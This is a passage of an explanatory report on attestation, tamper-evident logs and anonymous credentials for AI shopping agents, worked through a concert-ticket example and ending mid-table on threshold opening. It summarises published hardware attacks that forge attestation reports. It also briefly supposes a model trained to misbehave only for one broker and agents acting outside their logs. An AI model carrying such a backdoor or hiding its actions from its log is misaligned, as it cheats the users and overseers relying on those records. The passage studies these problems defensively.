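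The phone also has to make sure it is talking to the machine it has just checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar on *attested TLS*, which combines an attestation report with the usual method for encrypting internet connections. The researchers tested seven ways of combining the two. None stopped an attack in which a client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The flaw affects real systems, including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

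### What a valid report establishes

If every check succeeds and nobody has broken the hardware, the fan knows that a genuine processor launched code and configuration with the hash 6c09 and signed the report after the phone sent its challenge. The hash is useful only because an auditor examined the code behind it, since malicious software has a valid hash too. The hash is also measured at launch, so it stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in the approved code.

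The attestation report doesn't show that the agent's inputs can be trusted. The agent reaches the outside world through the operator's network and stores its files on the operator's disks. An encrypted connection to Seller A prevents the operator from changing the seller's pages, but the operator can still delay them, and the pages may contain false reviews.

The operator could also restore an old copy of the agent's saved files. If the agent keeps its own running total, the operator could let it spend $300, restart it from a copy made before the purchase, and have it spend another $300. The attestation report would still correctly show that the agent was running the approved software. The agent could detect the restoration by comparing its files with a counter that the operator can't turn back, but having the fan's bank keep the total would be simpler.

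The report also doesn't show that the fan agreed to anything. An operator can run the approved software on an order that nobody requested, so the seller still needs a mandate or approval signed by the fan.

### Attesting an AI model

Hardware can hash a model's weights, the numbers set during training, like any other file. Many attestation systems don't do this. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* gives the example of SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software in data centres, which can establish which server or container is running but not which weights it is using.

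Adding the weights' hash to the measurement fixes this only if the operator runs the model itself. Many operators instead send text to a model company's servers. A report from the operator's TEE covers only the program that sends the text, so the model company would have to supply another report for the model. If the model runs on a graphics processor, that processor needs its own attestation, with evidence that it belongs to the same machine.

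Even if the reports cover everything, including the weights, the standing instructions and the list of tools, the agent's choices still depend on the pages it reads and usually on some randomness in the model's output. Attestation can show that the operator is using the model that an independent laboratory tested. This is valuable because an operator might otherwise have a careful model tested and then run a cheaper one. But the laboratory's results are evidence only about the situations it tested.

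*Who is the 'I' in AI?* also proposes a "behavioural fingerprint", which tracks an agent's performance over time and compares it with that of the model the agent is supposed to use. This works without a TEE and might catch a crude substitution, but it would probably miss a model trained to behave normally except when one particular broker is selling the tickets.

### Physical attacks on server hardware

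Everything described so far holds only if the operator can't get around the processor's protection. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that someone with access to the server often can.

Their attacks exploit two weaknesses in how server TEEs encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The processor also can't detect when the encrypted data it reads is out of date. An earlier form of SGX, for personal computers, resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that server TEEs gave up stronger protection to encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

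All four of the main attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module:

| Attack | Products | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Sensitive data, and the ability to corrupt or replay encrypted memory |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key used for attestation |
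| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from software inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop, 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 | On TDX, access to protected memory and a forged launch measurement |

The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the attack's discoverers work. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives the cost of WireTap, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted the key within 45 minutes.

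Before TEE.fail, a published estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The Intel machines they attacked were fully updated and had the best possible attestation status. With a key from one of these machines, they could sign attestation reports for software that ran with no protection. They also presented the attestation of an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as their own, which let them run AI workloads unprotected while appearing to use Nvidia's confidential computing.

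In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged a report without stealing a key. Their device drops some writes to memory, so the processor carries on with old data. On TDX, they used it to replace the launch measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one. The hardware then produced a validly signed report containing the false measurement. In the ticket example, the operator's altered software would present the hash 6c09, and the fan's phone would release the payment details.

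They could also read another customer's protected memory, but only in TDX's default mode. The forged measurement also worked in TDX's stronger mode. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published the device's circuit designs and software. The $159 cost is for one device from a batch of ten and excludes labour.

These attacks would be hard for a stranger on the internet because all of them require physical access. According to an account of TEE.fail quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attacker must also control the core of the operating system. An operator with its own servers already has both. DDRop needs only one short visit to install the device, after which the attacker can do the rest through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the visitor could be a dishonest technician, someone who tampers with the server before delivery, or an authority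 that compels access.

### How the manufacturers responded

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope. Both companies had documented this limit before the attacks, so customers had some warning. But many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust whoever physically controls the machine.

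Existing servers will probably stay vulnerable, because Intel has indicated that it can't change their memory encryption with a software update. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel plans to drop SGX in favour of TDX, which both TEE.fail and DDRop also broke.

### Attacks that need only software

In 2026, researchers also broke AMD's protection without physical access to the hardware. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that lets the software managing a server's virtual machines read and change their protected memory, or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another way for privileged software to recover data from protected virtual machines.

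Manufacturers can often fix flaws of this kind with an update, and a verifier can refuse reports from machines that lack it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that undermines this defence on Milan, one generation of AMD server processors. The attack extracts the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys. As the title suggests, someone with this secret could probably make an outdated machine appear up to date.

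### When the operator has a reason to cheat

Chuang and colleagues found systems that depended on TEEs to restrain their own operators. One was BuilderNet, which assembles transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest BuilderNet operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection. In another network, Secret, every machine kept the same master key inside its TEE, so the researchers could obtain the key to all the network's confidential data by breaking into one machine.

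Seller A would make a similar mistake if it accepted any agent whose attestation shows that it runs approved software, and relied on that software to stop at four tickets per person. A broker who hosts the agents has the servers, plenty of time and a strong financial motive. The broker in the Beyoncé case allegedly made about $109 per ticket, so two tickets would pay for the parts of a DDRop device. With one stolen attestation key, a broker could sign reports for thousands of nonexistent agents until somebody noticed and revoked the key. Seller A should therefore count nullifiers on its own computers and treat the attestation as extra evidence at most.

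The fan is better protected if the agent's operator rents its servers from a large cloud provider. The operator then can't open the machine, and the provider has little to gain from cheating on concert tickets. A TEE is useful here because it keeps the operator's administrators and ordinary intruders out of the agent's memory. But an attestation report doesn't normally show who has physical possession of the machine, and the fan's phone would need that information too.

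Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets a verifier check that a processor is in a cloud provider's data centres. Each processor has a unique number, which appears in the attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificates. The cloud provider signs a certificate for the number of every processor in its data centres, and the verifier checks that this number matches the one from the report or the manufacturer. If a broker steals an attestation key from a server at home, the manufacturer's certificate still ties that key to the home server's number, which the cloud provider hasn't signed. In Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, the check added about five milliseconds.

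AMD's own version gives registered cloud providers special attestation keys, while Intel's lets a machine's owner sign a statement for it. Sakurai, who works for a confidential-computing company, designed TEE Anchor to work with several manufacturers' processors and to be open to any organisation.

All of these schemes assume that the organisation guards its machines properly, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach them. If the fan worries that the cloud provider itself will cheat, a certificate from that provider does not help. For a highly valuable secret, the fan would do better to keep the key on a phone or split it between companies that are unlikely to collude.

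### Changing an entry in a hash chain

The fan may also want to check afterwards what the agent did. The operator keeps the log, so the fan needs a way to notice if the operator rewrites it.

This small example of a hash chain uses simple arithmetic in place of a real hash function. The chain starts from 0. Each new hash is calculated by multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the amount of the new purchase, dividing by 997 and keeping the remainder.

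| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seller A, $280 | 31 × 0 + 280 = 280 | 280 |
| 2. Seller A, $450 | 31 × 280 + 450 = 9,130 | 157 |
| 3. Seller B, $60 | 31 × 157 + 60 = 4,927 | 939 |

The $450 purchase broke the fan's limit, and the operator wants to hide it by changing the amount to $150. If the operator edits only the amount, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 854 for the second entry instead of 157. So the operator recalculates the rest of the chain too:

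| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seller A, $280 | 31 × 0 + 280 = 280 | 280 |
| 2. Seller A, $150 | 31 × 280 + 150 = 8,830 | 854 |
| 3. Seller B, $60 | 31 × 854 + 60 = 26,534 | 612 |

The new chain is consistent, so the fan couldn't detect the change from the log alone. But if Seller B kept the original final hash, 939, it can act as a *witness*, because 939 doesn't match the new final hash, 612. A witness doesn't need to see the other entries, but its evidence is worth little if it is colluding with the broker. A witness that kept only the first hash, 280, couldn't detect the change, because that hash is the same in both chains.

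The arithmetic here is too weak for real use. If the operator also changed the third purchase to $387, the final hash would be 939 again. A collision-resistant hash function prevents this.

### Transparency logs

The operator could still fool witnesses who don't check with each other, by showing the chain ending in 939 to Seller B and the one ending in 612 to the fan. A *transparency service* makes this harder. The operator registers its latest hash with an independent organisation, which adds it to a public list and returns a signed receipt. The fan and Seller B can then check that they both have the registered chain.

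The organisation that runs the service could also cheat by showing different lists to different people, so outsiders need to compare what they receive. They don't have to download the whole list if the service arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, as World ID's registry does, because about 20 hashes are then enough to prove that one entry is among a million.

Ganesan's authenticator registers the latest hash of its log from time to time under the SCITT standard. Between registrations, copies of the hash in the agent's signed messages to sellers serve as evidence of the log's state. The authenticator also regularly replaces the key that signs its log, so that someone who steals the current key cannot forge entries signed with earlier keys.

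### Actions that never reach the log

Now suppose the operator never records the $450 purchase. The log has only two entries:

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seller A, $280 | 31 × 0 + 280 = 280 | 280 |
| 2. Seller B, $60 | 31 × 280 + 60 = 8,740 | 764 |

Every witness receives the same hashes, and nobody changes them. The chain is valid, and the transparency service's receipt is genuine. But the log shows $340 of spending, while the fan's bank statement shows $790. The fan can find the missing purchase only by comparing the log with a record that somebody else kept.

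A better arrangement makes the log entry a condition of the purchase. In Ganesan's design, one program both signs requests and writes the log, so an agent that skips the program has no signature to show the seller. This works only if the seller requires the signature. An agent with the fan's card number could buy from an ordinary website without involving the authenticator.

Some actions, such as editing a file on the agent's own machine, don't need a signature. The authenticator can't detect these actions, so it has to rely on reports from the runtime that launched the agent. Ganesan labels the resulting log entries as runtime-reported because they come from the agent's own software and therefore deserve less trust.

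An administrator can also switch the authenticator off. To make this detectable, the authenticator sends a short signed message, called a *heartbeat*, at regular intervals. If the heartbeats stop at 10:03 and resume at 10:06, the fan can prove that the authenticator was silent for three minutes, but not what the agent did during that time.

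## What hardware protection costs in privacy and open access

TEE Anchor can detect a stolen attestation key because every processor has its own number. When an operator's server reveals its number, the fan loses little privacy, since the server serves thousands of people. But a phone usually has one owner, so its number also identifies the fan.

Issuers still want phones to hold credentials. Frigo and shelat (2024) explain in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* that an anonymous credential is hard to revoke once people have copied it, because showing it doesn't reveal which credential it is. The usual solution is *device binding*. The issuer puts the phone's public key in the credential, and the phone's security chip signs a new number each time the credential is shown, so a copy is useless without the phone.

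But a phone that shows the same public key everywhere makes the fan's purchases linkable. The manufacturer's certificate, which shows that the key is in a genuine chip, also makes them linkable if it is unique to each phone.

### Hiding which device signed

A manufacturer can put the same attestation key in a large batch of devices. The FIDO Alliance's UAF protocol requires at least 100,000 devices per key, so Seller A would learn only that the fan has a phone from that batch. But a thief who extracts the key from one phone can sign for any number of phones that don't exist. Seller A can't tell these from the real ones, so it must either accept the forgeries or reject every phone in the batch.

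A third party can also replace the certificate. In the version for TPMs, each chip has a permanent *endorsement key*. The chip creates a new attestation key, signs it with the endorsement key and sends it to a *privacy certificate authority*, which certifies the new key. The fan can use a different attestation key at each seller. If a thief breaks into the chip, the authority can cancel its certificates and refuse to issue more. But the authority must be available whenever a chip needs a new key, and its records show which chip received each certificate. The fan loses their privacy if the authority shares those records with the sellers.

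Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, designed a scheme (DAA) that removes this authority. It works much like an anonymous credential:

1. The chip picks a secret number f. The issuer checks that the chip is genuine and signs f without seeing it.
2. For each attestation, the chip proves in zero knowledge that it has the issuer's signature on some secret.
3. The chip also sends a pseudonym N = Bᶠ (mod p) and proves that it used the same f. Here p is a public prime, and B is a number called the base.

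With a random base each time, nobody can link the chip's attestations. If the base instead comes from the seller's name, the chip has one pseudonym per seller. Suppose that p = 23 and f = 6. Seller A's base is 2 and Seller B's is 3:

Seller A: 2⁶ = 64 = 18 (mod 23)

Seller B: 3⁶ = 729 = 16 (mod 23)

With realistically large numbers, the sellers couldn't tell that 18 and 16 came from the same chip. If someone extracts and publishes the secret, Seller A can compute 2⁶, get 18 and refuse that chip from then on.

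A thief who keeps the secret private is harder to stop. With seller-specific bases, the thief always appears to Seller A as 18 and can buy only four tickets, whereas a stolen batch key would allow any number. With random bases, the thief could buy without limit until somebody found the secret. Publishing the secret also harms the phone's honest owner, because sellers can then test the pseudonyms in their old records against it, including those with random bases, and link the owner's past purchases.

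| Method | Who can recognise the device | If a thief extracts its key |
|---|---|---|
| One certificate per device | Every seller | Sellers can refuse that device alone |
| Batch key | Nobody, beyond its batch | Sellers must accept forgeries or refuse the batch |
| Privacy certificate authority | The authority, and any seller it helps | The authority can cut off the device once it knows of the theft |
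| DAA, seller-specific base | Each seller, but only across visits to that seller | The thief has one pseudonym per seller |
| DAA, random base | Nobody | The thief blends in until someone finds the secret |

Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) with seller-specific bases seems the best fit for a ticket limit. TPM manufacturers adopted DAA for their chips, although the encyclopedia article *Direct anonymous attestation* notes that the 2004 scheme was insecure and needed a fix. Phone manufacturers did not build DAA into their phones, which causes much of the difficulty with Europe's new identity system.

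### The European digital identity wallet

The European Union's eIDAS regulation requires every member state to offer its residents a *digital identity wallet*, a phone app that stores documents such as an identity card or driving licence and can prove facts recorded in them. Using one is voluntary, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from RIA, Estonia's information system authority.

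*Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones* (Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) describes two requirements that are hard to meet together. The regulation calls for unlinkable authentication, which in practice means anonymous credentials, and the wallet's technical framework requires device binding to secure hardware. But the secure chips in today's phones can essentially make only ECDSA signatures, a common elliptic-curve type, on the curve P-256. They lack the pairing-friendly curves that BBS credentials use, and manufacturers can't easily add them to phones that people already own. Issuers have the same problem, because many governments sign documents with hardware that supports only RSA or ECDSA.

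The first wallets will therefore use batches of single-use copies, each with its own key and signature. Frigo and shelat estimate that each user would need thousands of copies to show a different one to each relying party. A country that gave 1,000 copies to each of 10 million people would have to sign ten billion credentials, then replace them as they expired. If a wallet runs out of unused copies while offline, it must either reuse one, which makes the two showings linkable, or refuse to work. Hoepman (2024), in *Privacy Friendly Digital Identity Wallets?*, calls the arrangement cumbersome and asks whether it will be mandatory.

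More copies would not stop the issuer from recognising its own signatures. Hoepman and other cryptographers criticised the design in 2024. Their main conclusion, in *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF #200* (reposted by prplcdclnw), was that the proposal relied on methods not designed for such privacy requirements, and they saw no way to repair it without a larger redesign. Lehmann's slides go further, listing unlinkability between issuer and relying party as "impossible" with ECDSA and batches.

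That is true if the phone shows the signature to the seller. *Follow-up to Cryptographers' Feedback on the EUDI ARF* (2024) considers how to connect anonymous credentials to the hardware that phones already have. One approach keeps the ordinary signature but never shows it.

### Longfellow

Google's Longfellow, the proof system that Frigo and shelat describe, does this for existing ECDSA credentials. Slides by Google (2025) use the example of someone proving their age with a Massachusetts driving licence. The phone proves in zero knowledge that:

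1. Massachusetts signed the licence.
2. The licence contains a certain device key.
3. That device key signed the current session.
4. The licence includes the hash of an attribute that says "over 18", and the attribute is true.

The full version also checks that the licence hasn't expired. The verifier learns the issuer's public key and that the holder is over 18. The licence, the device key and both signatures stay hidden, so even the issuer can't link the proof to a particular licence. Massachusetts doesn't have to change how it signs licences, and the phone doesn't need a new chip.

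Similar proofs with older systems took one to three minutes and relied on shared parameters that someone had to generate honestly. In 2024, Longfellow took 1.17 seconds to create the proof on a Pixel 6 Pro phone and 0.68 seconds to check it. Proving a single ECDSA signature took only 0.08 seconds on the phone. Most of the computation went into hashing the document, which can be up to 2,231 bytes. Lehmann and Zacharakis give newer figures of about 500 milliseconds and 300 KB per proof.

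A 300 KB proof is manageable for an online ticket sale, though proofs from 100,000 buyers would total 30 GB. That size is less practical at the stadium door, where the seller might want to check the credential again. A phone transmitting at 424 kilobits per second over NFC, the short-range radio used for contactless payments, would need almost six seconds to send each proof.

Lehmann and Zacharakis also object to the size and rigidity of the *circuit*, the fixed list of calculations that the proof covers. Subtle errors in such circuits have repeatedly caused serious vulnerabilities. Adding a feature such as pseudonyms, which the ticket seller would need for its nullifiers, means redesigning and recertifying the circuit. Efforts to standardise these proof systems have gone on for more than eight years without agreement.

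In their alternative, the issuer switches to BBS while the phone keeps its ECDSA key. The phone shows the BBS credential in the usual unlinkable way and proves separately that a hidden device key signed the seller's number. Faz-Hernández, Ladd and Maram (2021) had already shown how to check an ECDSA signature without revealing the public key. Because the number is public and each signature is new, the phone can reveal part of the signature and avoid proving anything about a hash.

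| | Longfellow | BBS with a small circuit | BBS without a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer's signature | ECDSA, as now | BBS | BBS |
| Proof size | About 300 KB | About 1.5 KB | 172 KB |
| Time to create | About 0.5 s | 0.34 s | 0.36 s |
| Time to check | 0.68 s (2024 version) | 0.05 s | 0.68 s |

The Longfellow times are from phones and the BBS times are probably from a laptop, so the sizes are a better comparison. The small circuit would suit the stadium door, but it requires governments to replace their signing systems.

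The cryptographic findings of late 2026 complicate both options. If P-256 is weak, an attacker might forge an issuer's signatures, and Longfellow would accept them. Past showings would stay private, because the proof relies only on hash functions. Switching to BBS would replace the issuer's P-256 signatures with pairing-based cryptography, which is also on the NSA's list. The phone's own key would still use P-256.

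### The wallets in December 2026

The deadline for the wallets is 24 December 2026, and most countries will miss it. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as finding that nobody had deployed or certified a wallet by early 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reports that three of the 27 member states had delivered one by September. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said in early December that practically no country would be on time and that the European Commission was still developing the certification requirements. These accounts may differ because a country can release an app before anyone is able to certify it. Latvia now expects its wallet in the first half of 2027.

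Germany plans to launch its EUDI wallet on 2 January 2027. Biometric Update's *Germany's EUDI wallet push highlights Europe's implementation gap* reports that critics accuse the country of putting speed before security. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (2026) reports that experts who spoke to the German parliament also warned of "over-identification". When an official identity check takes one tap, a ticket seller has less reason to settle for proof that the buyer is a distinct person and may ask for a name instead. A zero-knowledge proof cannot prevent this, because the buyer would be agreeing to reveal the name, even if only to avoid missing the concert.

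### Manufacturers as gatekeepers

Even a perfectly private system of this kind works only for people with an approved device. People without a suitable phone can still use an identity card instead of the European wallet. Two proposals from technology companies applied hardware checks to ordinary web browsing.

Google's *Web Environment Integrity* would have let a website ask for a signed statement about the visitor's browser, operating system and device. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues that users would have lost control both to the attester that signed the statement, which would have decided which devices and operating systems qualified, and to the website, which would have decided which software to accept. If websites had adopted lists of approved browsers, introducing a new browser would have been virtually impossible. Google abandoned the proposal in 2023.

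Apple's *Private Access Tokens*, introduced in 2022, reveal much less. They use Privacy Pass, in which Apple, the attester, checks the device and a separate company, the issuer, issues the tokens. Each device gets a limited number of tokens. Apple and the issuer could track users if they colluded, but a website by itself can't link two visits.

There is a good case for using hardware this way. Devices are scarce because software can't create another genuine phone. If a used phone with a suitable chip costs $100, the broker in the Beyoncé case would have to spend $190,600 on 1,906 phones, at four tickets each. That is 23% of what the broker allegedly made, compared with about 3% for renting credentials at Idena's highest price of $14. Checking a token also takes little computation, and people already own the phones, so nobody has to visit an Orb. Mozilla agrees that Apple's tokens have shown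 that rate limits work.

The scarcity of devices constrains the broker less than it seems to, because the broker can reuse the phones for the next concert or sell them. The limit also applies to each device rather than each person, so a fan with a phone, a tablet and a laptop could buy 12 tickets, while a family that shares one phone could buy only four.

Mozilla's main objection to device checks, in *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era*, is that they give a few hardware and operating-system vendors power over which devices and software can use the web. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that such checks exclude older devices and their owners. Its test for any new system is whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. Cloudflare thinks the effort should stop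 if attestation from certain manufacturers becomes the only signal that works.

Mozilla has a commercial interest here, because it competes with Apple and Google but doesn't make phones. Its objection is still strong, especially for agents. An agent that a fan writes at home can obey every limit and still fail a check for approved software. Apple and Google also offer their own assistants, and they would decide which competing agents pass.

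According to Cloudflare, a system can have any two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability, but not all three. Device attestation gives up decentralisation. Mozilla would rather let many organisations vouch for users, based on anything an attacker can't cheaply acquire in bulk, such as a paid subscription, an email address or a phone number. Mozilla and Cloudflare are working on a design for this called PACT. Such evidence may be enough to limit free articles, but phone numbers and email addresses have already failed to limit concert ticket purchases, as the SIM boxes in the FTC's complaints show. A seller that accepts several kinds of evidence to keep a sale open to everyone also makes its limit easier to evade, because a broker will use whichever kind is cheapest.

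### A phone-bound credential and an agent elsewhere

The fan's agent runs on an operator's server, but the credential works only with a chip in the fan's phone. The issuer intended this restriction, because if the fan could move the key to the operator's server, the fan could just as easily move it to a broker's.

The agent could forward Seller A's challenge to the phone each time, and the phone would sign it, create the proof and send it back. An intruder on the server would find no key to steal. But the agent would stop working whenever the phone was switched off or had no signal, perhaps during the few minutes when tickets were available.

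The phone also needs a rule for when to answer requests. If it requires a fingerprint every time, the fan will soon approve prompts without reading them, but if it answers automatically, it will sign for whoever controls the agent. The student who rents out a World ID could leave an old phone plugged in at home to answer a broker's requests, about 3,000 an hour at 1.17 seconds per proof. Device binding prevents people from copying a credential but not from forwarding requests to it, so the seller still needs nullifiers.

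The other option is a *separate credential for the agent*, like the one Ganesan's design gives a cloud agent when a job moves off the fan's laptop. An anonymous version could work as follows:

1. The agent creates a key pair for Seller A and sends the phone its public key and the seller's challenge.
2. The phone shows the fan the mandate. After the fan approves, the chip signs a hash of the challenge, the agent's key, the mandate and the concert's nullifier.
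3. The phone proves in zero knowledge that the signature came from the device key in a valid credential, and that the nullifier is correct.
4. Seller A checks the proof and records the agent's key with the nullifier. The agent then signs its own requests until the mandate expires.

Longfellow already proves that the device key signed the session, so the second step might need little new cryptography. The nullifier would need an addition to the circuit. Seller A would recognise the agent's key at each visit, but Seller B would see a different key.

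| | Ask the phone each time | Separate agent credential |
|---|---|---|
| Phone needed | For every showing | Once per seller |
| If an intruder controls the server | Can send requests to the phone while the access lasts | Can use the agent's key until it expires or the seller revokes it |
| What one seller can link | Only purchases with the same nullifier | Everything the agent does with that key |
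| What renting requires of the student | A phone that stays connected | One approval |

The separate credential is better for routine purchases, and a new signature from the phone is better for an expensive order that the fan can't cancel. A seller can combine them by accepting the agent's key for seats up to $150 and requiring the phone's signature for seats above that price.

Mozilla suggests that an agent could carry its user's credentials, leaving the user accountable for the agent, or that the operator could vouch for its own agents. If the operator vouches, the fan doesn't need a suitable phone. But operators count accounts, so this wouldn't enforce the seller's limit per person.

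The European wallet's single-use copies suit agents poorly. Each copy is tied to a key in the phone, so an agent running on a server can't take copies with it. If it goes through the phone each time, it uses up one copy per proof. An agent comparing prices at 50 sellers that require proof of a person before showing seats would use 50 copies before buying a ticket.

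## Revoking, blocking and tracing agents whose owners are hidden

An anonymous buyer's agent pays Seller A $560 for four tickets. After the concert, the buyer tells the bank that the payment was fraudulent and gets the money back. Seller A has a nullifier, 7f3a, and a virtual card number, but not the buyer's name. It wants to hold somebody accountable, which could mean three different things.

Seller A may want to *refuse this buyer* next time, which only requires recognising the buyer. It may want the issuer to *cancel the buyer's credential* everywhere. The issuer then has to know which credential to cancel, but the sellers don't have to know whose it is. Or Seller A may want *its $560 back*. To sue, it needs the name and address of a legal person.

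### Cancelling a credential without exposing its holder

A seller can't look up an anonymous credential on a list of cancelled serial numbers, because the credential never shows one.

The simplest substitute is *short expiry*. Each credential lasts one day, and the issuer doesn't renew the ones it wants to cancel. A stolen credential can still work for up to a day. An issuer with 10 million holders has to renew about 116 credentials a second, or nearly 2,800 a second if they last only an hour. The issuer also sees who renews and when, and a phone that can't reach the issuer has no valid credential once its current one expires.

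An *accumulator* compresses the set of valid credentials into one number. Josh Benaloh and Michael de Mare introduced the idea in 1993. In 2002, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya showed how to remove members and how to prove membership in zero knowledge. The small RSA modulus from the blind-signature example, n = 3233, is enough to show how an accumulator works.

The issuer gives each holder a prime number. The fan gets 3, another customer gets 5 and a broker gets 7. Starting from 2, the issuer computes and publishes

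2^(3 × 5 × 7) = 2917 (mod 3233)

The fan's phone stores a *witness*, which is 2 raised to everybody else's primes:

2^(5 × 7) = 2774 (mod 3233)

Raising the witness to the fan's own prime gives the published number, since 2774³ = 2917 (mod 3233). When the issuer cancels the broker's credential, it publishes a new number that leaves out the 7:

2^(3 × 5) = 438 (mod 3233)

The fan's old witness no longer works, but the phone can repair it with public information:

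2774 / 438² = 32 (mod 3233)

The exponent is 2 because 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, and suitable exponents exist for any two different primes. The new witness passes, since 32³ = 438 (mod 3233). To pass, the broker would need a number whose seventh power is 438 (mod 3233). With a modulus of realistic size, nobody knows how to find such a number without the modulus's secret factors.

The phone proves to Seller A in zero knowledge that it knows a witness for the prime in its credential. It doesn't send the prime or the witness, because they would identify the fan. The proof is the same size whether there are a thousand holders or ten million.

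The updates are the burdensome part, because every cancellation changes every remaining holder's witness. If the issuer cancels 1% of 10 million credentials a year, a phone that has been off for a month has to process about 8,200 cancellations before it can buy anything. How soon a cancellation takes effect depends on how often sellers download the published number. A seller that downloads it every hour may accept a cancelled credential for up to an hour. Sellers should also refuse proofs against old numbers, partly because such a proof reveals that the holder's phone has been offline, which shrinks the anonymity set.

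Expiry and accumulators work when a fan reports a stolen phone, because the issuer knows which credential that fan has. They don't help Seller A with the reversed payment. The seller can send the code 7f3a to the issuer, but the issuer can't tell which holder produced it.

### Refusing a buyer whom nobody can name

Seller A can refuse 7f3a immediately and with almost no effort, but that nullifier applies to only one concert. A second nullifier that lasted the whole year would keep the buyer out for longer, but it would also let Seller A link all the purchases each honest customer made that year.

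An *anonymous blocklist* avoids this. In BLAC, which Patrick Tsang and colleagues published in 2007, the phone sends a new tag with each purchase. It computes the tag from the holder's secret and a random base, as in direct anonymous attestation. If a purchase goes wrong, the seller puts its tag on a public list. Every later buyer must prove in zero knowledge that their secret did not produce any tag on the list.

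Suppose the buyer who reversed the payment has the secret 6. The tag for that purchase used the base 5:

5⁶ = 8 (mod 23)

Seller A lists the pair (5, 8). The fan's secret is 9, and 5⁹ = 11 (mod 23), so the fan's phone can prove that its secret doesn't give 8, without revealing the 9. The other buyer's phone can't produce this proof, so Seller A refuses that buyer without learning who they are or which earlier purchases they made.

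This adds work for everybody else, since each buyer needs a proof for each entry. If a proof took one millisecond to check, a list of 10,000 tags would take the seller ten seconds per buyer, or about 278 hours of processor time for 100,000 buyers. In a later system, PEREA, each holder proves only that their last few tags aren't listed. The work then no longer grows with the list, but the seller has to notice the abuse before the holder has made that many further purchases. Payment disputes can arrive weeks later, by which time a busy broker would have made too many purchases to be blocked for the disputed one.

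| Method | Who can start it | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | The issuer, or a holder who reports a loss | Up to the credential's lifetime | Constant renewals for everybody |
| Accumulator | The issuer, or a holder who reports a loss | Until the seller uses the new number | Every holder must process every cancellation |
| List of nullifiers | The seller | None | The seller can link purchases within one context |
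| Anonymous blocklist | The seller | None once the tag is listed | Every buyer proves something about every entry |

A seller can also block a buyer by mistake. The card in the $560 purchase may really have been stolen, or somebody may have hijacked the agent. A blocked buyer can appeal without giving a name, by proving that the listed tag came from their secret and then explaining what happened. If an agent was hijacked, the seller could refuse only that agent's key and still accept the person's other agents. A dishonest broker who is blocked will rent another credential.

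### Identity escrow

None of these methods gets the $560 back. In 1998, Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank proposed *identity escrow* for cases like this. The buyer gives the seller something from which a designated third party could recover the buyer's name, but not the name itself. The seller can check that recovery would work, and the third party is involved only if somebody needs the name.

With later tools, the purchase could go like this:

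1. The fan's phone encrypts the fan's enrolment number with the public key of the designated party, called the *opener*.
2. The phone proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted number is the one in its valid credential. Otherwise, a dishonest buyer could encrypt a stranger's number or nonsense.
3. The proof also covers the order, so Seller A can't later attach the encrypted number to a different purchase and frame the fan.
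4. Seller A stores the encrypted number, which it can't read.
5. If a court orders it, the opener decrypts the number and the issuer looks up the name.

*Group signatures*, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, serve much the same purpose. Any member of a group can sign for the group, and outsiders can't tell which member signed, but a manager can open the signature to find out. If the fan's phone signs a fresh challenge from Seller A this way, the result is identity escrow. In stronger versions, each member has a secret that the manager never learns, so the manager can't forge a signature to incriminate a member. The manager also has to prove that an opening is correct.

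A single opener can still open every signature it receives without telling anyone. *Threshold opening* divides the opener's key among n parties so that any t of them can open a record together, and fewer than t can't. The usual method hides the key in a line or curve. Suppose the key is 7, and three parties get points on the line y = 7 + 4x:

| Party | x | Share, y |
|---|---|---|
| A court | 1 | 11 |
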